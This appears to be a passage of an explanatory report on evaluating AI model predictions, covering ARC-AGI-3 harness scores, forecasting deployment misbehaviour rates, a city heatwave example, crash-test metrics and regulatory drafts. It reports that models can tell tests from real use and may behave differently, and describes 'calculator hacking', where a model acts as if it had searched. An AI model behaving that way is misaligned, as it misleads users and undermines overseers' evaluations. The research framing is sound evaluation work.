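OpenAI has argued that this understates Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after researchers turned on two settings, one that retains the model's reasoning and one that condenses old context. The Decoder reported this as a claim that Sol beats Opus 5. But the 38.3% is from the public games, while the 30.2% is from games that ARC Prize keeps semi-private, which were harder for Sol.

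Sol's score on the semi-private games would depend on how the improvement carries over. If the settings multiply the score by the same factor there, Sol's 7.8% becomes about 22%, and Opus 5 stays ahead. If they add the same 25 points, it becomes about 33%, and Sol overtakes Opus 5. Opus 5 might also score higher with a harness suited to it, and it may not have reached its best score on the existing one, since ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that there was only time to test it at high effort. The order could have reversed, but the evidence doesn't show that it did.

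News coverage mixed results from the two harnesses in the same way. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, when the comparable figure for Astra was 62.7%. Astra was ahead either way, so the mistake affected only the size of its lead.

The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because it gives every model the same conditions. The adapter is better for predicting how Astra will perform in a product that retains its reasoning, since it is closer to that use. Neither score measures the model's performance outside such games, which have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, according to ARC Prize. A harness that works for one game can also be useless for another of the same kind. The Decoder reports that an older model, Opus 4.6, scored 97.1% on one game with a hand-made harness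 and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

### Rates of unwanted behaviour before and after release

Developers also test how often a model misbehaves, for example by deceiving users or producing forbidden content. The rates in these tests are usually not meant to match those in real use. One of OpenAI's standard tests, Challenging Prompts, consists of real prompts chosen because they made earlier models misbehave. Models can also often distinguish tests from real use, and may behave differently in tests. When OpenAI researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from each group of traditional tests and 5.4% of those with real users.

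In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast how often a new model would misbehave in real use. They took recent conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply from each, and had the new model write that reply instead. A separate AI model then checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies showing each kind was the forecast. After release, the researchers ran the same checks on real conversations with the new model. GPT-5.2 recognized only 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, so they are much closer to real use.

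The study scores direction and size separately. The table gives the main results, the last three for GPT-5.4.

| Question | Simulation | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Direction, if the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold | Right in 12 of 13 cases | Challenging Prompts: 7 of 13 |
| Size, all kinds of misbehaviour | Closer in 11 of 20 | A forecast of no change |
| Size, if the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold | Closer in 8 of 11 | A forecast of no change |
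| Size, if the real rate changed less | Closer in 3 of 9 | A forecast of no change |

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes, while the older test did about as well as chance. The simulation's predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and model, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

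That correlation compares states, not responses, and some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so a forecast that repeated the previous model's rates could score well. In the planned test for GPT-5.4, the simulation scored slightly worse on average than such a forecast, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

One very large error may account for much of the simulation's shortfall against the no-change forecast. In "calculator hacking", a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The test used a likelihood score, which penalizes a forecast more when it gave the real count a lower probability. By that formula, the simulation's penalty for calculator hacking was slightly larger than its whole shortfall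 over all 20 kinds of behaviour. How much of the shortfall this error explains also depends on how well the no-change forecast predicted calculator hacking.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with conversations from GPT-5.4's own release. This splits the error into two factors:

forecast / real rate = (rate with old conversations / rate with new conversations) × (rate with new conversations / real rate)

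The first factor measures the effect of users asking different things, and the second measures how far the simulation differs from the real product. The second caused most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect the main problem was a difference in how the simulation generated replies, and report that they have since fixed it. The two errors can partly cancel, as with an emulator and its parent simulation.

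The evidence that the simulation predicts rates better than Challenging Prompts is weaker than it first appears. The difference was not statistically significant for the forecasts made before release (p = 0.13). The researchers then improved the simulation, still without seeing the real rates, and p fell to 0.006. After they had seen the rates, they corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts, which raised p to 0.047. They say this final result should not count as confirmatory.

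Outside researchers, who have no access to OpenAI's conversations, could use the same method with public ones. With WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error grew from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. In 64% of comparisons, the method still correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often. This is better than chance but too unreliable for choosing between two models based on one behaviour.

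### Rankings and safety limits

Suppose a developer had decided not to release GPT-5.4 if calculator hacking would occur in more than 10 of every 100,000 replies. The forecast of 1.7 would have met this limit, but the real rate was 35.2, more than three times the limit. Because most forecasts were within a factor of five of the real rate, the developer might have added a safety margin by requiring a forecast of no more than 2, a fifth of the limit. The forecast of 1.7 would still have passed.

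Even a perfect ranking would not show whether a model meets a limit. If a test makes every model's rate look 21 times lower than it is, the models stay in the right order, but any model with a real rate of up to 210 per 100,000 would pass a limit of 10 per 100,000. In a correct ranking of five models, all five may be above the limit or well below it.

The developer needs only the direction of the change when the previous model's rate in real use was already below 10 per 100,000. If that rate was 4 and the new model misbehaves less often, the new model is also below 10. The simulation predicted the direction well when the change was large. The comparison works only if people use both models in similar ways. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show that the forecasts stay accurate after a step-change in what a model can do, such as when it gets access to new tools.

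Very strict limits are harder to check. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of containing any. Even if the simulation is perfectly realistic, developers would need about 30 million conversations without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations where failures are likely and then correcting for that choice, but this can't reveal a failure that only a new kind of use would trigger.

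## Setting up a two-part test

A two-part test judges the pattern of a model's predicted response separately from its magnitude. The two verdicts are useful only if evaluators connect each to a decision, so the procedure starts with the decision rather than the data.

### The procedure

1. Name the decision that the prediction will serve. Write down whether it depends on the order of the items, the size of the change at particular places or a total, because this determines which errors matter.
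2. Define the response exactly, including the outcome, the control condition, the averaging period and the units. If these stay open, evaluators can later switch to a version that flatters the model, such as a correlation of final temperatures instead of changes.
3. Choose reference data that are independent of the model's training, tuning and errors, count near-duplicate cases only once, and estimate the noise. Noise limits the score that even a perfect model can get.
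4. Fix the regions, measures and thresholds in writing before anyone scores a prediction. A threshold is too strict if one half of the reference data fails it when scored against the other half.
5. Score three baselines on the same test. A forecast of no change shows whether the model is better than nothing, the average training response shows whether it knows anything specific to the new condition, and a linear model shows whether it knows more than simple scaling. Near 60°S, a linear regression matched the pattern of Subel and Zanna's ocean emulator.
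6. Report sign agreement, centred correlation, amplitude ratio, mean offset and peak ratio separately. Give their spread over several training runs with different random starting points (seeds) and over several saved versions of the model (checkpoints).
7. Repeat the test in steps, from conditions close to the training data to conditions as new as those of the intended use.

Repeated simulations with one trained model show how much chance affects the results, but they can't replace training the model several times, because they can all share an error from the same training run. Henn and colleagues required five simulations from each atmosphere model to estimate natural variability, and noted that a reliable estimate of the response may need more.

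Navarro, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do Machine Learning Climate Models Work in Changing Climate Dynamics?*, scored four AI climate emulators only by root-mean-square error. They suggest that a 20–30% increase in that error could mean the models underestimate the frequency and severity of extreme events, but the score alone cannot show this.

Their results do show why the steps matter. In the standard test, the emulators had to predict an intermediate emissions scenario after training on lower and higher ones. When Navarro and colleagues withheld a different intermediate scenario, the temperature error of one emulator, U-Net, fell by 11–25%, depending on which climate model it imitated. When they withheld the lowest or the highest scenario, the error rose by 28–69%. Some scenarios may simply be harder to predict, but the results fit the view that an intermediate scenario mostly tests interpolation.

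### What each result allows

| Pattern | Magnitude | Suitable uses | Unsuitable uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Local decisions and totals | Conditions much newer than those tested |
| Right | Wrong | Setting priorities, such as which district to protect or which gene to study first | Design limits, budgets and safety thresholds |
| Wrong | Right on average | A total or average over all items | Any decision about a particular place or item |
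| Wrong | Wrong | Finding out what is wrong with the model | Any decision |

A model with the right pattern and the wrong magnitude can move up to the first row if a multiplier corrects it, but only if the multiplier meets the conditions for rescaling.

The third row needs care because a total is right only for the weights used in the test. In the invented five-region example, Model B was right on average only because every region counted equally. If 60% of the people lived in North and 10% in each of the other regions, the average person would experience 0.9 °C of warming, but Model B would predict 1.5 °C. Evaluators should therefore weight the average by whatever matters to the decision, such as population or the number of air conditioners.

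### A city prepares for record heat

Suppose a city with eight equally populated districts has an AI model that calculates each district's afternoon temperature from the regional weather. The model learned from years in which the city never got hotter than 36 °C. Last summer the temperature reached a record 39 °C, and the city now wants to prepare for 42 °C. It also has a physics-based simulation, but that is too slow to run for more than a few heatwaves. The AI model can run thousands, with different winds and starting conditions.

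The city has to decide where to open three new cooling centres and how much extra power to secure. Its existing centres and power supply are sufficient for an ordinary hot day of 33 °C, so both decisions depend on how far temperatures rise above that. The response is each district's temperature in the heatwave minus its temperature on an ordinary hot day. Each degree of average rise adds 40 megawatts to electricity demand.

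Before scoring anything, the city sets these thresholds, which all five training runs of the model have to meet:

| Decision | Measure | Threshold | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling centres | Heat missed | At most 0.5 °C, and less than any baseline | Below this, access to the centres matters more than temperature |
| Cooling centres | Centred correlation | At least 0.71 | With eight unrelated districts, chance produces a stronger correlation less than 5% of the time |
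| Power supply | Predicted average rise / real average rise | 90–125% | Reserves can cover a 10% shortfall; a large surplus is expensive |
| Power supply | Peak ratio | At least 0.9 | Each district has its own substation, which can overload |

"Heat missed" is the average real rise in the three districts that warmed most, minus the average real rise in the three that the model ranks highest.

The table below shows the results for last summer's record. The linear baseline takes each district's average rise in the training heatwaves and multiplies it by 2.4, because the countryside around the city warmed 2.4 times as much as in those heatwaves.

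| District | Measured rise (°C) | AI model (°C) | Linear baseline (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old Town | 8.0 | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| Mill | 7.4 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| Station | 6.6 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Market | 6.2 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Riverside | 5.6 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| University | 5.2 | 4.2 | 6.5 |
| Hillside | 4.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| Harbour | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Average | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| Root-mean-square error | – | 1.59 | 0.94 |

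The linear baseline has a clearly lower root-mean-square error than the AI model. But if the city used the baseline, it would put the new centres in Old Town, Market and University, and miss 0.87 °C of heat. With the AI model, it would choose Old Town, Mill and Market, and miss only 0.13 °C. The AI model's correlation with the measurements is 0.96, compared with 0.73 for the baseline. The baseline passes the correlation threshold of 0.71 even though two of its three districts are wrong, which is why the city also checks the choice of districts. Sign agreement is 100% for both, since every district gets hotter.

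To estimate the noise, the city splits the thermometers in each district into two halves and calculates the rise from each half. The two results typically differ by 0.6 °C, so the average of all the thermometers has a noise of about 0.3 °C. Correcting for this raises the AI model's amplitude ratio only from 0.64 to 0.66, so noise does not explain why its predictions are too weak. But with this much noise, the measurements can't reliably show whether Station or Market warmed more, since the rises in the two districts differ by only 0.4 °C.

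The city then compares the record with a milder heatwave that the developers left out of training and with a simulated 42 °C heatwave.

| Heatwave | Reference | Correlation | Average rise, model / reference | Peak ratio | Heat missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 °C | Thermometers | 0.95 | 2.9 / 3.0 °C (97%) | 0.97 | 0.1 °C |
| 39 °C | Thermometers | 0.96 | 4.5 / 6.0 °C (75%) | 0.73 | 0.1 °C |
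| 42 °C | Physics-based simulation | 0.93 | 5.4 / 9.0 °C (60%) | 0.57 | 0.3 °C |

In the 42 °C test, the five training runs had correlations between 0.89 and 0.94 and predicted 54–64% of the average rise. All five ranked Old Town and Mill highest, with either Station or Market third. The runs also met both cooling-centre thresholds in the other two tests.

The city can therefore use the AI model to choose districts. It should open centres in Old Town and Mill, and use other criteria, such as the number of elderly residents, to choose between Station and Market.

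The city should not use the model to size the power supply. At 42 °C it would need 360 extra megawatts, but the model predicts only 216. Multiplying by 1.33, which corrects the average for the record heatwave, would give 288 megawatts, still 20% too low. The linear baseline is closer. It predicts an average rise of 7.8 °C, or 312 megawatts, but also misses the 90% threshold.

The remaining option is the physics-based simulation. For the record heatwave, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the thermometer readings and captured 95% of the average rise. The city could plan for the simulation's 360 megawatts plus a 10% margin, or about 400 megawatts. Nobody has measured the city at 42 °C, so this figure is less certain than the check at 39 °C suggests.

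### Separate scores in crash testing

Car engineers already score different kinds of disagreement separately. *Road vehicles — Objective rating metric for non-ambiguous signals* (2023) describes how to compare a curve from a crash simulation, such as seat belt force over time, with the curve from a physical test. It is the final draft of the current edition of ISO/TS 18571, a specification from the International Organization for Standardization.

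Four scores, each from 0 to 1, compare the two curves. The corridor score measures how close they are at every moment. The phase score is lower the further engineers have to shift the simulated curve in time to get the best match. The magnitude score compares the heights of the curves, and the slope score compares their steepness.

A delay can look like an error in size. To prevent this, the ISO method first corrects the time shift, then stretches or compresses the time axis locally to line up the peaks and valleys before comparing the heights.

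The four scores are finally combined into one rating:

rating = 0.4 × corridor + 0.2 × phase + 0.2 × magnitude + 0.2 × slope

This can hide a serious error. Suppose the real belt force is zero half the time and 6 kilonewtons the other half, and a simulation gets the timing right but predicts only 3 kilonewtons. *A Hybrid Simulation–Physical Data-Driven Framework for Occupant Injury Prediction* (2026), a study of landmine blasts under vehicles, provides the remaining settings needed for the calculation. The magnitude score is 0 when the average height error is 50%, and the slope score is 0 when the slope error is 200%.

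| Score | Result for the half-strength simulation |
|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.50 |
| Phase | 1.00 |
| Magnitude | 0 |
| Slope | 0.75 |
| Combined rating | 0.55 |

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, requires a rating above 0.5 for the main sensors, including the one on the shoulder belt, so the half-strength simulation would pass.

Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Virtual Testing Protocol* (2025), in force since January 2026, has a separate test of magnitude. It divides each injury measure, such as chest compression, by its permitted limit, and the simulated and physical results must differ by less than 30 percentage points. If the physical test reaches 80% of the limit and the simulation only 40%, the simulation fails.

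This second test is still fairly lenient. A simulation that reaches 66% of the limit passes even if the physical test reaches 95%, although the first result suggests a comfortable margin and the second almost none. Euro NCAP also skips the comparison when the physical test stays below half of the limit. That is reasonable when injuries are far from dangerous, but it would miss a simulation that wrongly predicts a dangerous injury.

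These rules cover physics-based simulations, and ISO limits its specification to vehicle safety. An evaluator of an AI model could still copy the design, with one requirement for the whole curve and another for the quantity the decision depends on. It would be better to set a minimum for the magnitude score too, so that good timing can't compensate for a low one.

### Official guidance on AI models

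Recent drafts from medicines regulators include much of this procedure but don't separate pattern agreement from magnitude agreement. One is the 2025 consultation draft of *Annex 22*, a set of rules for AI in the manufacture of medicines from PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates. Under the draft, manufacturers should describe the model's intended use in detail, divide the possible inputs into subgroups where relevant, and approve the measures and acceptance criteria before testing starts. The criteria can differ between subgroups.

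The draft also has strict rules on keeping test data independent. Developers must not have access to test data split off from a common pool, and manufacturers must record when and how many times they used the test data. Staff who have seen the data should not train the same model, or should at least work with a colleague who hasn't.

The PIC/S draft gives example measures only for models that classify products, for instance as "accept" or "reject". Two of these measures, sensitivity and specificity, separate missed defects from false alarms. For a model that predicts a quantity, the draft requires only suitable measures, so a manufacturer could comply with a single error score.

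The draft may still change. It excludes generative AI and large language models from critical uses, but according to GMP Publishing's news item *Annex 22*, the European Medicines Agency is reassessing this exclusion and scheduled a workshop for summer 2026.

In January 2025, the FDA, the US medicines regulator, issued draft guidance proposing a seven-step framework for AI models that support decisions about drugs. Developers define the question, define the model's role in answering it, assess the risk, write a plan for establishing the model's credibility, carry out the plan, document the results and any deviations, and decide whether the model is adequate for that role. None of the steps specifically tests pattern and magnitude separately, but a developer could include such a test in the plan.

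One of the FDA's examples shows why that would be worthwhile. A manufacturer uses an AI model to check from images whether vials contain enough of an injectable drug. The FDA rates the risk as medium because wrong volumes could cause medication errors, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch. A model could rank the vials correctly from emptiest to fullest but read every volume 5% too high, and so approve some underfilled vials.

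### Objections to the procedure

When a test produces two scores, a developer can publish only the more flattering one. The developer of the city's heat model could advertise the correlation of 0.96 and leave out the 25% shortfall. Testing more regions makes this easier. If a useless model has a 5% chance of passing each test, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests. Using a single score doesn't solve this, because developers can choose which one to publish. The solution is to decide before testing which measure will be used for which decision, and then to publish all the results.

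Euro NCAP similarly requires manufacturers to submit their simulations at least two weeks before the physical tests. If a simulation fails, they may be allowed to repeat it, but they can adjust only the recorded crash pulse and the starting positions of the dummy, seat and belt, to match what happened in the laboratory. Under its *Safe Driving Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025), Euro NCAP also randomly selects which predictions to verify physically. These rules make it hard to select results afterwards, but the tests aren't fully independent, since manufacturers may already have tuned their models with earlier sled tests.

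Thresholds can also seem arbitrary, and some are. Euro NCAP's protocol gives no reason for 0.5 or for 30 percentage points. ISO's settings are partly justified because they were chosen so that the phase, magnitude and slope scores closely match experts' ratings. PIC/S sets a more useful minimum by requiring a model to do at least as well as the process it replaces. The best thresholds usually come from the decision the prediction will inform, as with the 10% shortfall that the city's power reserves can cover.

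Evaluators can also check whether a different threshold would change the verdict. If neighbouring districts were so similar that the city effectively had only five districts, the required correlation would rise from 0.71 to 0.88, and all five runs of the heat model would still pass. The power verdict would change only if the city could tolerate a shortfall of almost half. If a small change in the threshold reverses the verdict, the evaluator should report the result as borderline.

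The most serious objection is that passing at one level of novelty is weak evidence that a model will pass at the next. The heat model predicted 97% of the average rise at 36 °C, so anyone who stopped testing there would have trusted its predictions for the power supply. The landmine study had a similar problem with a physics-based simulation, whose ratings fell below 0.5 in one test, probably because the blast was stronger than those the researchers had optimized it for. They then excluded simulated data for very strong blasts.

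Testing in steps doesn't remove this problem, but it shows where a model starts to fail and whether the error is growing. GlobalAutoRegs' *H3 Dummies For Virtual Testing* describes how Euro NCAP certifies computer models of crash-test dummies this way. Engineers first check basic properties such as mass and dimensions, then the neck, chest and knee separately, and finally the whole dummy in a low-severity and a high-severity crash. A failure in the last stage is easier to trace if the parts have already passed.

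Failure at an extreme step also doesn't rule out milder uses. Henn and colleagues caution that how an AI model behaves when every sea is 2 or 4 °C warmer may not indicate how useful it is near the historical climate. Evaluators should therefore approve a model for a stated range and keep checking that its inputs stay within that range, as PIC/S recommends. If the city reaches 40 °C next summer, the city should score the heat model on measurements from those days before using it again.
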